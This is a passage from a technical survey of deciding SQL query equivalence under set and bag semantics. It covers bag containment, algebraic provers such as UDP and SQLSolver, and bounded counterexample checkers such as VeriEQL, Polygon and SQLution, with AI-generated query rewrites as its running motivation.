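The theorem means that under bag semantics an optimizer can only reorder the joins in a plain conjunctive query, whereas under set semantics it can also remove redundant ones. Chaudhuri and Vardi saw this as an after-the-fact justification for commercial systems' emphasis on join order. The same limit applies to an AI system, so its useful rewrites have to draw on constraints, subqueries, aggregates or other features beyond those of plain conjunctive queries.

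Constraints make some of the lost rewrites valid again. Removing the join between `orders` and `customers` is also correct for bags, because `id` is a key and every order matches exactly one customer. If an order could match two customers, the join would return it twice. Chirkova and Genesereth identify which chase steps preserve the number of copies of each row. Once those steps have been applied and repeated atoms of duplicate-free tables removed, the original queries are equivalent exactly when the resulting queries are isomorphic.

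Queries with `EXISTS` or `IN` mix the two semantics. The shop's original query counts each customer separately, but it doesn't matter how many orders a customer has. Chirkova (2013) proves in *Combined-Semantics Equivalence Is Decidable For a Practical Class of Conjunctive Queries* that equivalence is decidable for a class that appears to include all conjunctive queries of this mixed kind that SQL can express. One of the paper's examples selects sales made on 1 January 2012 if there is a sale with the same store, item and amount. Every sale matches itself, so the subquery is redundant. But if the date condition is inside the subquery instead, the query also returns sales from other days that match a sale on 1 January, so the subquery can't be removed.

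Equivalence of aggregate queries can be decided with the same tests. `COUNT` returns the number of copies, so two grouped counts over conjunctive queries are equivalent when the underlying queries are bag equivalent. The same applies to `SUM`. For `MAX`, set equivalence is enough because duplicates don't affect the result. Ioannidis and Ramakrishnan give the example of a table of employees' hours in each department. Someone who works five hours in each of two departments has two identical rows of name and hours. Removing one leaves the maximum unchanged but halves the sum.

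In another of their examples, a company wants to know, for each pair of a factory and a warehouse in the same city, how many transport units are based there. Two other queries have already matched factories with transport units and warehouses with transport units, so a rewriting system might try to save work by joining those two results on the city. The join returns the right pairs, but in a city with three transport units each pair appears nine times instead of three, so the count is wrong.

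Deciding equivalence for unions under bag semantics is also exactly as hard as graph isomorphism. Unlike under set semantics, an optimizer can't drop a branch of `UNION ALL` just because another branch contains it, since both branches contribute copies of rows to the result.

Isomorphism is too strict a test for queries with order comparisons. Chen and Green give two queries that both require a table to contain three values x, y and z in all six possible orders. The first query also requires that z is the largest and that x and y differ, while the second requires that x is the smallest and that y and z differ. For the values 1, 2 and 3, the first query has the matches (1, 2, 3) and (2, 1, 3), and the second has (1, 2, 3) and (1, 3, 2). Both queries find two matches for every such triple, although no renaming turns one into the other. The correct test, by Werner Nutt and others, expands each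 query into a list of all complete orderings and compares the lists. It uses polynomial memory, and it takes polynomial time if no table occurs twice in a query.

### The open problem of bag containment

Equivalence of conjunctive queries is easier to decide for bags than for sets, but containment is harder. One query is contained in another under bag semantics if the second always returns each row at least as many times as the first. In 1993, Chaudhuri and Vardi could not determine whether an algorithm can decide this. Marcinkowski and Ostropolski-Nalewaja call this "one of the most intriguing open problems in database theory". Konstantinidis and colleagues still described it as open in September 2026, as did Badia and colleagues in October 2026.

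*The Complexity of Homomorphism Reconstruction Revisited* (2026) gives an equivalent formulation without databases: given two structures A and B, does some structure X have more homomorphisms from A than from B?

An example from Chaudhuri and Vardi shows how arithmetic enters:

```
Q6(x, z) :- p(x), q(u, x), q(v, z), r(z)
Q7(x, z) :- p(x), q(u, y), q(v, y), r(z)
```

Here d(y) is the number of rows of q with y in the second column. If p contains x once and r contains z once, Q6 returns the row (x, z) d(x)·d(z) times, and Q7 returns it Σ d(y)² times, summing over all y. When x and z differ, this sum includes d(x)² + d(z)², which is at least 2·d(x)·d(z). When they are equal, it includes d(x)², which equals d(x)·d(z). So Q6 is contained in Q7. The simplest sufficient test misses this because it requires a homomorphism from Q7 to Q6 that covers every atom of Q6. No such homomorphism exists, since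 y would have to map to both x and z.

*Bag Containment of Join-On-Free Queries* (Konstantinidis and Mogavero, 2025) gives an algorithm for deciding whether one query is bag-contained in another when the first query joins only on columns that it also outputs. A 2026 article by Konstantinidis and colleagues extends the method to join-uniform queries, for tables without duplicate rows. In a join-uniform query, atoms connected through non-output variables form a group, and every atom contains all of its group's non-output variables. For example, if there are no output columns, `follows(x, y), blocks(y, x)` is join-uniform, but `E(x, y), E(y, z)` isn't, because the first atom lacks z. The second query can be any conjunctive query.

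Adding just unions or just "not equal" conditions makes containment undecidable. The proof for unions encodes polynomials. It is also undecidable whether a given linear function of the first query's count never exceeds the second query's count.

A rewrite has to return every row exactly as often as the original. For conjunctive queries, the isomorphism test decides this without deciding containment first, so the open problem of bag containment matters less for checking rewrites than its fame suggests. Containment alone would accept wrong rewrites. For example, the shop's original query is contained in rewrite A, which returns each buyer's name once per order and therefore at least once. Suciu (2026) writes in University of Washington course slides that query optimization "is all about query equivalence". Bag containment would be more useful for other tasks, such as bounding how many rows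 a query can return.

### Results by type of query, and SQL features they leave out

In the table, "comparisons" means `<`, `<=` and "not equal", and GI stands for graph isomorphism.

| Queries | Semantics | Equivalence decidable? | Complexity of equivalence | Containment decidable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunctive | set | yes | NP-complete | yes |
| Conjunctive | bag | yes | same as GI | open |
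| Unions of conjunctive queries | set | yes | NP-complete | yes |
| Unions of conjunctive queries | bag | yes | same as GI | no |
| Conjunctive with comparisons | set | yes | Π₂ᵖ-complete | yes |
| Conjunctive with comparisons | bag | yes | polynomial memory suffices | no |
| Conjunctive with negated atoms | set | yes | Π₂ᵖ-complete, or coNEXP-complete without a limit on columns | yes |
| Conjunctive with negated atoms | bag | yes | same as GI | open |
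| Conjunctive with keys and foreign keys | set | if the chase stops | at least NP-hard | if the chase stops |
| Conjunctive with keys and foreign keys | bag | if the chase stops | at least as hard as GI | open |
| Conjunctive with `EXISTS` subqueries | mixed | yes, for Chirkova's class | at least NP-hard | open |
| One `COUNT` or `SUM` over a conjunctive query | bag | yes | same as GI | not applicable |

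Some combinations are decidable too. Badia and colleagues prove this for bag equivalence of unions that contain both "not equal" conditions and negated atoms.

Many everyday SQL features are not directly covered by any test in the table, including outer joins, `EXCEPT`, most uses of `NOT EXISTS`, arithmetic, text patterns with `LIKE`, conditions on aggregates with `HAVING`, window functions, recursion, and `ORDER BY` with `LIMIT`. A query with one of these features may still be easy to compare with a particular rewrite.

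The theory also leaves out NULL, which affects even the simplest queries. Q1 and Q2 are equivalent as sets in the theory. But if E contains the row (NULL, b), Q2 returns NULL in SQL, while Q1 returns nothing because NULL does not match itself in a join. A checker that applies the homomorphism test to real SQL must account for which columns can contain NULL.

Nested aggregates are common in rewrites by language models. Fathollahzadeh and colleagues give an example where the original query counts the rows of a join between users and their posts, badges and history entries. The model's version counts each user's posts, badges and history entries separately, multiplies the three counts, and sums the products across users. This avoids building the large join and gives the same result unless no user has all three. In that case, `COUNT(*)` returns 0, whereas `SUM` over no rows returns NULL.

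## Provers that turn queries into algebra and call a solver

These provers translate each query into a formula in which the tables are unknowns. If algebraic rules turn one query's formula into the other's, the two queries agree on every database, whatever its size, just as the rules of algebra establish that x(y + z) = xy + xz for all numbers. These tools accept much more of SQL than the classes of queries for which equivalence is decidable.

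### Formulas that count copies of a row

A U-expression is a formula for the number of times a row t appears in a query's answer. Chu, Murphy and colleagues (2018), in *Axiomatic Foundations and Algorithms for Deciding Semantic Equivalences of SQL Queries*, introduced the name. For a table R, R(t) is the number of stored copies of t, which is 0 if t is absent. A condition in square brackets counts as 1 if it is true and as 0 otherwise. The formula for a whole query follows from the formulas for its parts:

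| SQL | Number of copies of row t |
|---|---|
| `SELECT * FROM R WHERE b` | R(t) × [b holds for t] |
| `SELECT a FROM R` | Σr [r.a = t] × R(r) |
| `SELECT * FROM R CROSS JOIN S` | R(r) × S(s), where t is r followed by s |
| `R UNION ALL S` | R(t) + S(t) |
| `SELECT DISTINCT * FROM R` | ‖R(t)‖ |
| the condition `EXISTS (Q)` | ‖Σu Q(u)‖ |
| the condition `NOT EXISTS (Q)` | not(Σu Q(u)) |

Σr means summing over every possible row r, whether or not the table contains it. Absent rows add nothing, because R(r) is 0 for them. The double bars, called "squash", leave 0 as it is and turn every other number into 1. The function "not" turns 0 into 1 and every other number into 0.

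Many rewrites then reduce to school algebra. For example, filtering the combined rows of R and S gives (R(t) + S(t)) × [b], and filtering each table before combining them gives R(t) × [b] + S(t) × [b]. These are equal by the distributive law, whatever the tables contain.

### The shop's queries as formulas

Writing cust and ord for the shop's two tables, the original query and rewrites A and C become:

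```
original(t) = Σc [c.name = t] × cust(c)
              × ‖ Σo [o.customer_id = c.id] × ord(o) ‖

A(t)        = Σc [c.name = t] × cust(c)
              × Σo [o.customer_id = c.id] × ord(o)

C(t)        = Σc [c.name = t] × cust(c)
              × Σb [b = c.id] × ‖ Σo [o.customer_id = b] × ord(o) ‖
```

The inner sum over o is the number of orders that customer c has placed. In the example data it is 2 for the first Ann and 1 for the second. Query A adds these counts and returns Ann three times, while the original squashes each count to 1 and returns Ann twice.

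In C, b stands for a row of the list of buyers. Only b = c.id makes [b = c.id] equal to 1, so every other term in the sum over b is zero. The general rule is Σb [b = e] × f(b) = f(e). Applying it removes the sum over b and replaces b with c.id, which leaves the original's formula. This step uses no constraint and no fact about the data.

A's formula is the original's without the squash. The two are equal if the number of orders per customer, call it S, is always 0 or 1. To derive this from the schema, a prover needs the uniqueness constraint in algebraic form. Chu and colleagues write the rule that k is a key of R as

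[r.k = s.k] × R(r) × R(s) = [r = s] × R(r).

Two stored rows with the same key must therefore be the same row, and the table holds it only once. If `customer_id` is unique in `orders`, the square of S simplifies:

```
S × S = Σo Σp [o.customer_id = c.id] × [p.customer_id = c.id] × ord(o) × ord(p)
      = Σo Σp [o.customer_id = c.id] × [o = p] × ord(o)
      = Σo [o.customer_id = c.id] × ord(o)
      = S
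```

The second line holds because both customer numbers equal c.id, so they equal each other and the key rule applies. The third line removes the sum over p in the same way as the sum over b. A number that equals its own square is 0 or 1, and squashing changes neither, so A is equivalent to the original. Without the constraint, the second line does not follow, and a customer with two orders gives S = 2.

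Foreign keys can also be written as algebra. The shop's foreign key becomes ord(o) = ord(o) × Σc [c.id = o.customer_id] × cust(c), meaning that each order matches exactly one customer. A prover can replace the right side with the left to drop a join with `customers`. The anonymous order (13, NULL) would break this rule because it makes the right side 0. Chu and colleagues' prover does not support NULL.

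### Proofs by algebra alone: HoTTSQL, Cosette and UDP

Earlier attempts to verify rewrites in a proof assistant modelled tables as lists. *HoTTSQL* (Chu, Weitz and colleagues, 2016) explains that such proofs need induction over the lists and a separate argument that row order doesn't matter. Proving that two filters can swap places took 65 lines in an earlier system and 10 in HoTTSQL.

Counting formulas cause a different difficulty, because the sum for a choice of columns has infinitely many terms. A proof would normally have to show, for every intermediate result, that only finitely many terms are above zero. HoTTSQL avoids this by allowing a row to occur infinitely often, so every sum has a value. It represents these possibly infinite numbers with homotopy type theory, a branch of logic available as a library for the proof assistant Coq. People write most of the proofs by hand, but HoTTSQL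 finds them automatically for conjunctive queries. For example, joining a table with itself on column a and then selecting the distinct values of a gives ‖S × S‖, where S is Σr [r.a = t] × R(r). This equals ‖S‖, so the join is redundant.

In *Cosette* (2017), Chu, Wang and colleagues combined such proofs with a search for counterexamples. The tool first looks for a small database on which the queries differ. If it finds none within a time limit, it passes the queries to Coq, which tries prewritten proof strategies and lets users add their own proofs. The 2017 paper calls Cosette fully automated, but the 2018 paper by some of the same researchers reports that it could prove none of the test rules automatically and that one manual proof ran to 320 lines. The 2018 paper also says that Cosette does not support foreign keys because they are difficult to express in the homotopy type theory library.

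UDP, the prover in the 2018 paper, replaces that library with a short list of axioms, including the ones used above on the shop's queries. It works as follows:

1. Multiply out each U-expression into a sum of terms. Each term is a sum over rows of a product of conditions, table counts, one squashed part and one negated part.
2. Simplify the terms with the equality rule and the rules for keys and foreign keys until nothing changes.
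3. Pair the terms of one query with the terms of the other, and pair the row variables within them, trying every possibility.
4. Accept a pairing if the tables are the same, the conditions follow from each other by the rules of equality, and the squashed and negated parts also match when compared recursively.

For squashed parts, UDP first removes redundant factors, much as Chandra and Merlin's method removes redundant atoms. UDP is complete for unions of conjunctive queries under both set and bag semantics. It runs inside the proof assistant Lean, which checks every proof, but the code that parses SQL and translates it into formulas is not verified.

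Step 2 resembles the chase and, like it, can run forever if foreign keys form a cycle, but Chu and colleagues never saw this in their tests. Multiplying out can in theory make formulas exponentially longer, but in the tests they grew by a few per cent. UDP's axioms hold for infinite tables as well as finite ones, so it cannot prove equivalences that depend on tables being finite, such as the one about employees handing over to each other.

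A more practical weakness appears in this pair, which comes from the tests of Apache Calcite, an open-source query optimizer:

```
SELECT * FROM (SELECT * FROM emp WHERE deptno = 10) AS t
WHERE t.deptno + 5 > t.empno

SELECT * FROM (SELECT * FROM emp WHERE deptno = 10) AS t
WHERE 15 > t.empno
```

UDP cannot prove that these are equivalent, because none of its axioms imply that 10 + 5 is 15.

Later summaries of these tools sometimes disagree with the original papers. Mohamed and colleagues describe UDP's procedure but call it Cosette. Ding, Wang and colleagues state in *Proving Query Equivalence Using Linear Integer Arithmetic* (2023) that UDP can handle `UNION`, but UDP's own paper lists `UNION` under set semantics as unsupported, along with NULL, `CASE` and `PARTITION BY`.

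### What an SMT solver can and cannot take over

An SMT solver receives a logical formula and looks for values of its variables that make the formula true, using built-in rules for integers and other kinds of data. It returns "satisfiable" with such values, "unsatisfiable" if none exist, or "unknown". In an example from *A Symbolic Approach to Proving Query Equivalence Under Bag Semantics* (Zhou, Arulrai and colleagues, 2020), "x + 5 > 10 and x > 3" is satisfiable, for instance with x = 6, while "x + 5 > 10 and x < 4" is unsatisfiable.

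To prove that two conditions are equivalent, a tool sends the solver a formula stating that they differ. For the pair that UDP could not prove, the formula is "`deptno` is 10, and exactly one of `deptno + 5 > empno` and `15 > empno` is true". The solver returns "unsatisfiable", which is a proof for all integers because the solver works on the inequalities themselves instead of trying values one by one.

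For whole queries, the corresponding formula is "there is a row t with f₁(t) ≠ f₂(t)", where f₁ and f₂ are the two U-expressions. But the solver's language has no symbol for a sum over every possible row, and a prover can't write the sum out in full as a bounded checker can. Replacing each sum with an unknown number would let the solver assign different values to two sums that are always equal, so it would report differences that no database can produce.

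### Symbolic rows: EQUITAS and SPES

EQUITAS avoids sums by not counting rows. It describes one arbitrary row of each query's answer with two variables per column, one for the value and one for whether the value is NULL. Zhou and colleagues illustrate this with two queries on a table of employees. The first returns the department number and location of employees whose department number is above 10. The second groups employees by department and location and keeps the groups whose department number plus five is above 15.

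EQUITAS uses the solver to check that whenever the first query's condition holds, the second's also holds and the output columns are equal. It then repeats the check in the other direction. Both checks succeed, so every row in one answer also appears in the other. This proves the queries equivalent only under set semantics, which ignores duplicate rows. If three employees share a department and a location, the first query returns three rows and the second returns one. The shop's rewrites A and B would also pass under set semantics.

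SPES, by the same research group, works under bag semantics. It tries to show that the two answers always have the same number of rows, so their rows can be paired one to one, and that paired rows are always identical. It uses two symbolic rows to represent an arbitrary pair, and builds the pairing from the innermost subqueries outwards.

In one of the paper's examples, the first query joins employees with departments, keeps the rows where `dept_id + 5 = 15`, and sums the salaries for each location. The second keeps the rows where `dept_id = 10` and groups by both location and `dept_id`. The inner joins read the same tables, so each combination of an employee and a department in one query is matched with the same combination in the other, and the solver confirms that both filters keep the same combinations. All remaining rows have department 10, so adding `dept_id` to the grouping doesn't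 split any group. Each group therefore contains the same salaries in both queries, so the sums must be equal.

Such a pairing requires two queries with similar structures. According to Mohamed and colleagues, neither EQUITAS nor SPES can process a pair with different numbers of joins, or queries that use intersection or difference. Language models often change these features when they rewrite a query.

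### Handling the sums: WeTune and SQLSolver

WeTune (2022) discovers new rewrite rules by generating many candidates and discarding those it cannot verify. Its built-in verifier, as Ding and colleagues describe it, translates U-expressions into logical formulas and sends them to an SMT solver. If each query has a single sum, the verifier drops both sums and checks that the expressions inside them are equal for every row. Sums with equal terms are equal, so this is sound. It also proves some pairs that are too different in form for UDP and SPES. But it covers only a few shapes of formula. The following pair, adapted from an example in the paper, is not among them:

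```
SELECT name FROM products WHERE price <= 50
UNION ALL
SELECT name FROM products WHERE price > 50 AND stock < 10

SELECT name FROM products WHERE price <= 50 OR stock < 10
```

The first query has two sums and the second has one, so there is nothing to compare term by term. (The queries are equivalent only if `price` is never NULL, a condition that the paper does not mention for its own version. If the price is missing and the stock is 5, only the second query returns the row.)

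SQLSolver, the prover that Ding and colleagues present in the 2023 paper, can prove this pair. It considers what one row adds to all the sums at once:

1. Call the sums for the two branches of the first query v₁ and v₂, and the sum for the second query v₃. The queries differ if v₁ + v₂ ≠ v₃ for some output value.
2. Take any row of `products`, stored n times, that has this output value in the `name` column. If its price is at most 50, it adds (n, 0, n) to (v₁, v₂, v₃). If its price is above 50 and its stock is below 10, it adds (0, n, n). Otherwise it adds nothing.
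3. Every one of these contributions is a multiple of (1, 0, 1) or (0, 1, 1). However many rows the table has, the total is therefore λ₁(1, 0, 1) + λ₂(0, 1, 1) for some whole numbers λ₁ and λ₂ that are not negative.
4. The SMT solver receives v₁ + v₂ ≠ v₃ together with v₁ = λ₁, v₂ = λ₂ and v₃ = λ₁ + λ₂. This is unsatisfiable, so the queries are equivalent.

Step 3 turns a sum of unknown length into a formula with two extra variables. It relies on a theory called LIA*, where LIA stands for linear integer arithmetic. LIA allows addition, comparison and multiplication by constants, but not multiplication of two variables. The star adds sums of arbitrarily many vectors that satisfy an LIA formula. Researchers had already proved that a finite number of vectors is always enough to describe all the possible totals.

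Real queries often contain a sum inside another sum. One of the paper's examples has the same form as the shop's original query and rewrite C, where one query uses `IN` and the other joins with a `DISTINCT` subquery. SQLSolver translates the inner sums first. For a given customer, let u be the inner sum in the original and w the inner sum in C. Both formulas include a test that the customer's `id` is not NULL, which is inside u in the original but outside w in C.

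Whether the `id` is NULL depends on the customer, not the orders, so SQLSolver moves this condition out of the inner sums and treats the two cases separately. If the `id` is not NULL, each matching order adds the same number to u and w, so u equals w. If it is NULL, u is 0, and the test outside the sum sets C's contribution to 0 as well. A customer row stored n times therefore adds either (n, n) or (0, 0) to the two answers. The totals have the form λ(1, 1), which contradicts the assumption that they differ.

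For rewrite A, the formula multiplies the number of copies of the customer row by the number of matching orders, which LIA does not allow. SQLSolver replaces each such product with a new variable, constrained only to be 0 exactly when one of the factors is 0. The new formula allows more values than the old one, so if it is unsatisfiable, the queries are equivalent, but if it is satisfiable, they may or may not differ. For A, a customer can now add n to one answer and any positive number to the other, so the formula is satisfiable and SQLSolver finds no proof.

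SQLSolver also defines what aggregates compute. It treats `COUNT` and `SUM` as sums over rows, `MAX` as a value that some row in the group has and no row exceeds, and `AVG` as the number that, multiplied by the count, equals the sum. It can therefore prove that a query that counts per group is equivalent to one that counts per group, groups again and adds up the counts. The paper reports that UDP, SPES and WeTune all fail on this pair.

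Another of the paper's aggregate examples is wrong for actual SQL. The paper presents a query for `COUNT(x)` over rows with x = 1 as equivalent to one for `SUM(x)` over rows with x + 1 = 2. If the table has no such row, the count is 0 but the sum is NULL. The example's formulas leave this case out, so a solver given those formulas can't account for it.

### Recursive matching with a solver: QED

QED (2024) returns to UDP's approach of matching normal forms, but uses an SMT solver to compare the conditions. The QED project consists of a parser, a prover and a "disprover" that searches for counterexamples. The following pair finds customers with an order numbered above 10:

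```
SELECT name FROM customers
WHERE id IN (SELECT customer_id FROM orders
             WHERE order_id + 5 > 15)

SELECT name FROM customers
WHERE EXISTS (SELECT * FROM orders
              WHERE customer_id = id AND order_id > 10)
```

The proof has four steps:

1. In normal form, both queries are a sum over customers c of [c.name = t] × cust(c) × a squashed sum over orders.
2. Each query reads `customers` once outside the subquery, so there is only one way to pair the outer rows.
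3. The squashed parts contain queries of their own, and the procedure calls itself on them. Each reads `orders` once, so again there is one pairing. The solver receives the claim that "`customer_id = id` and `order_id + 5 > 15`" differs from "`customer_id = id` and `order_id > 10`" for some values. This is unsatisfiable, so the squashed parts are equal.
4. Both squashed parts are replaced by the same symbol, and the solver confirms that the remaining conditions and the output column agree.

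UDP would reach step 3 and fail on the arithmetic. Under bag semantics, QED's algorithm is complete for a class of queries whose filters and output columns may use any expression the solver can decide. Outside this class, QED can miss equivalent pairs, according to the project's page.

Recursive matching also works for many queries with aggregates. If two calls of `SUM` have equivalent inputs, their results are equal, whatever `SUM` computes. But recursive matching cannot prove that one count equals a sum of smaller counts, because both the functions and their inputs differ.

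Mohamed and colleagues instead build tables into the SMT solver cvc5. The solver has a data type for bags of rows, with operations for filtering, joining and choosing columns, so queries need no translation into sums. Users can also check other properties, such as whether one query's answer always contains another's or whether a query ever returns a row. The version Mohamed and colleagues describe doesn't support aggregates.

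### Why a prover returns "unknown"

Many provers treat aggregates as uninterpreted functions, constrained only to give equal outputs for equal inputs. This is enough when both queries compute the same aggregate over equivalent subqueries, but not to prove that `COUNT(*)` and `SUM(1)` agree in a grouped query, because nothing in the formula connects the two functions. Ke and colleagues point out that the solver can then find counterexamples in which the functions behave in ways they never do in SQL.

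Products of variables are difficult for any solver, since no algorithm can decide all polynomial equations over the integers. SQLSolver replaces products with new variables, which makes the formulas linear but discards nearly everything about the products. For example, the linear formulas do not imply that x² + y² is at least 2xy, which is needed to show that `P EXCEPT ALL Q` is always empty for the polynomial queries discussed earlier. Rewrites by language models can run into the same limit. Verifying the rewrite that multiplies three counts for each user, for example, requires both a definition of `COUNT` and reasoning about products.

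Type conversions, text functions and dates cause failures when the prover or its solver has no rules for them. Most of UDP's failures on queries it could parse involved integer arithmetic and string casts, and Chu and colleagues also mention concatenating strings and converting them to dates. Cosette's counterexample search represents strings as integers, so it can test whether two strings are equal but can't match a pattern with `LIKE`. SQLSolver separates string conditions from the sums and passes those conditions to the SMT solver, so it can handle a pair where one query has `y = 'string'` and the other has `y LIKE 'string'`.

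U-expressions record how many copies of each row a query returns but not their positions, so sorting is a problem for all provers based on them. SQLSolver therefore compares the `ORDER BY` clauses by their form. According to Ding and colleagues (2026), both queries must have the same number of these clauses, matching clauses must sort by the same columns in the same direction, the subqueries they sort must be equivalent, and any `LIMIT` and `OFFSET` must match. These conditions reject some obviously correct rewrites. If `id` is a primary key, `ORDER BY id` and `ORDER BY id, name` always give the same order, but the clauses do not match.

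Before comparing the clauses, SQLSolver simplifies them, for example by removing `ORDER BY` from subqueries where it has no effect. One simplification in the 2023 paper is incorrect as printed. When a query combines a sorted and limited subquery with another table by `UNION ALL` and applies the same sorting and limit to the result, the rule removes the subquery's sorting and limit. Suppose the subquery's table contains 1, 2 and 3, the other table contains 0, and both limits are `LIMIT 1 OFFSET 1`, which skips one row and returns the next. The inner limit leaves 2, and the outer limit returns 2 from the rows 0 and 2. Without the inner limit, the query returns 1 from the rows 0, 1, 2 and 3. The rule would be correct for `UNION ALL` if the offset were 0.

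A prover can also run out of time. If a table occurs n times in each query, there are n! ways to pair the occurrences, which is 120 for five and more than 3.6 million for ten. In Chu and colleagues' tests, UDP reached its 30-minute limit without a proof on one equivalent pair of very long queries and on the "count bug", a well-known incorrect rewrite of a subquery with `COUNT`. UDP's output was the same for both pairs, so a user could not have used it to tell which rewrite was wrong.

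## Searching for a database on which the two queries differ

When a prover returns "unknown", a counterexample can still prove that the queries differ, and finding one is often fast. Testing tools run both queries on real or generated data and compare the results. Bounded checkers use an SMT solver to determine whether the queries return different results on any database up to a certain size.

### Running both queries on data

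The cheapest test uses the data the company already has. This is how Narasayya and Chaudhuri discarded about a third of their rewrites. But the test misses every error that depends on rows the database happens not to contain. Suppose the shop's `orders` table also has a `price` column. Each of these faulty rewrites passes until the data contains one particular case:

| Original | Faulty rewrite | The answers differ only if |
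|---|---|---|
| `price > 50` | `price >= 50` | a price is exactly 50 |
| customers without orders, using `NOT EXISTS` | the same, using `NOT IN` | an order has no customer number |
| orders per customer, counted over a `LEFT JOIN` | the same count over a plain `JOIN` | a customer has no orders |
| `SUM(price)` | `SUM(DISTINCT price)` | two orders have the same price |

In the third row, the `LEFT JOIN` keeps customers who match no order, so the original lists them with a count of 0, while the plain join drops them.

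Samples of the data are worse. If a developer copies 1% of the customers and, independently, 1% of the orders, the chance that a particular customer and both of their orders are in the copy is one in a million. The copy also contains orders whose customers are missing, which violates the foreign key, so a difference between the queries may not be a genuine counterexample.

Random data does not help much either. He et al. tried DataFiller, a program that fills tables with random values, on their LeetCode pairs, each made up of a query that LeetCode had accepted as correct and a reference solution. With 1,000 databases of 100 rows per table, DataFiller found counterexamples for 0.5% of the pairs, while their bounded checker VeriEQL found them for 14.9%. Random rows seldom satisfy several conditions at once, so both queries often return nothing. The test also never included an empty table, because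 every table had 100 rows.

Chandra, Chawda and colleagues (2014), in *Data Generation for Testing and Grading SQL Queries*, design the data around typical mistakes instead. For a comparison between two values, their system XData generates three databases, in which the first value is smaller than, equal to or larger than the second. Any wrong comparison operator gives a different result on at least one of them. To expose a wrong type of join, XData adds a row with no match in the other table. For aggregates, it generates three rows, two with the same value and one with a different value. With the values 5, 5 and 7, for example, `SUM`, `COUNT`, `AVG`, `MAX` and `MIN` all give different results, and so do the `DISTINCT` versions of the first three.

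XData's tests are designed to catch one mistake at a time. They usually catch queries with several mistakes too, but Chandra and colleagues do not guarantee this. A language model that restructures a whole query can introduce errors quite unlike a single wrong operator.

Large test suites can also miss errors. Yuepeng Wang, one of VeriEQL's developers, says in SFU's *New CS research strengthens data systems with advanced SQL verification tool* (2026) that most programming-exercise sites run a finite number of tests, "maybe hundreds or thousands". He and his colleagues reported wrong queries that LeetCode had accepted for 17 problems, and LeetCode had confirmed and fixed 13 of these by the time they submitted their paper. The existing tests often had no case with NULL.

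### One symbolic row

A bounded checker leaves the values in the tables open and lets the solver choose them. Ding and colleagues explain this with two queries about hotels:

```
Q1:  SELECT * FROM hotel WHERE star < 4
     UNION ALL
     SELECT * FROM hotel WHERE price < 500

Q2:  SELECT * FROM hotel WHERE star < 4
```

With a bound of one row, VeriEQL's method describes the table by one symbolic row. It has three unknown integers, `id`, `star` and `price`, and a true-or-false variable `del`, which is true if the row is absent. Q1 can return up to two rows, r₁ and r₂, and Q2 can return one, r₃. The formula has these parts:

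1. r₁ is absent exactly when the hotel is absent or `star < 4` is false. Its other values equal the hotel's.
2. r₂ is absent exactly when the hotel is absent or `price < 500` is false. Its other values equal the hotel's.
3. r₃ follows the same rule as r₁.
4. The two answers differ, either in their number of rows or in the number of copies of some row.

The solver looks for values that satisfy all four parts. A hotel with five stars and a price of 400 does, because Q1 returns it once and Q2 returns nothing. So does a three-star hotel at the same price, which Q1 returns twice and Q2 once. A three-star hotel at 600 does not, because both queries return it once. (The formula printed in the paper compares the numbers of absent rows, which would wrongly make this last hotel a counterexample. He and colleagues' original version counts the rows that are present.)

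If no values satisfied the formula, the queries would agree on every table with at most one hotel, whatever the hotel's stars and price, and no finite number of tests could establish that.

The checker also adds integrity constraints to the formula. For a table with two rows and a primary key `id`, it adds that neither `id` is NULL and that the two `id` values differ. When He et al. left the constraints out on the LeetCode pairs, VeriEQL produced 11,390 counterexamples, of which only 2,754 were genuine. With the constraints, it produced 3,586, and the two queries returned different answers in MySQL on 3,584 of them. The answers should have differed on the other two as well, but a bug in MySQL made them the same.

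### Smaller formulas

VeriEQL creates a list of symbolic rows for the result of every step of a query. Its formulas grow quickly because joining lists of n and m rows produces nm rows, and comparing the final answers as bags means comparing rows in all positions. Ding and colleagues measured this growth on a pair of queries whose syntax trees have 29 nodes in total. The formula had 2,916 nodes with a bound of one row per table and 18,001 with a bound of three.

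*Polygon* (Zhao, Wang and Wang, 2025) keeps the lists but considers only some of the possibilities at a time. Its example comes from a LeetCode problem that asks for each invoice's customer and that customer's number of contacts. The faulty query joins the customer table a second time, so it counts a contact twice if two customers share an email address. The smallest counterexample needs two customers, and VeriEQL took 132 seconds to find a counterexample for the original, longer queries.

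Polygon first guesses how the rows behave at each step, for example which customers match which contacts. Two customers and two contacts allow 2⁴ = 16 patterns of matches. Fixing one pattern makes the formula much easier to solve, and with the right guesses the solver needed 0.02 seconds for this example. If a formula has no solution, Polygon finds which guesses conflict, rules out that combination and tries others. It can also leave some guesses open to cover many patterns at once. With a limit of one minute per pair, Polygon refuted 5,497 of He and colleagues' 24,455 pairs, compared with 3,177 for VeriEQL.

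SQLution, Ding and colleagues' own checker, replaces the lists with U-expressions, the formulas that count copies of a row. If the table contains n copies of a hotel, the condition for a counterexample is

n × [star < 4] + n × [price < 500] ≠ n × [star < 4].

Subtracting the common term leaves n × [price < 500] ≠ 0, so any hotel priced below 500 is a counterexample. This formula has 26 nodes, while the list-based one has 179.

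Most U-expressions contain sums over all possible rows, which a solver can't process directly. But if a table has at most two different rows, x₁ and x₂, every other row contributes zero to the sum. SQLution can then replace the sum with two terms, one for x₁ and one for x₂, without changing its value. Its rules find a finite list of rows for every sum, including nested sums.

SQLution bounds the number of distinct rows but allows each to occur any number of times, unless a constraint forbids it. It can therefore distinguish `SELECT a FROM r` from `SELECT DISTINCT a FROM r` with a bound of one, using a table that contains the same row twice. VeriEQL and Polygon need a bound of two.

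To handle `LIMIT` and `OFFSET`, SQLution counts how many rows come before each row in the sorted order. With `LIMIT 10 OFFSET 20`, it keeps the rows that have at least 20 and fewer than 30 others before them. This works only if no two rows tie, so Ding and colleagues excluded 37 of their original 1,034 pairs as ambiguous. They would also have to exclude the Discourse query with `LIMIT 20` and no `ORDER BY`. SQLution is also stricter than a rewriting agent needs when only one of the queries has an `ORDER BY`. It reports the pair as non-equivalent whenever the unsorted query can return two different rows, even though sorting an unsorted query's result affects only its speed.

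The remaining 997 pairs, all of which SQLution could process and 716 of which Polygon supported, each consist of a query by an AI system and the reference answer from Spider. How many of the 271 non-equivalent pairs each tool refuted depends on the bound:

| Tool | Bound 1 | Bound 2 | Bound 3 | Bound 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQLution | 191 | 257 | 265 | 269 |
| Polygon | 105 | 138 | 140 | 140 |
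| VeriEQL | 70 | 79 | 81 | 81 |

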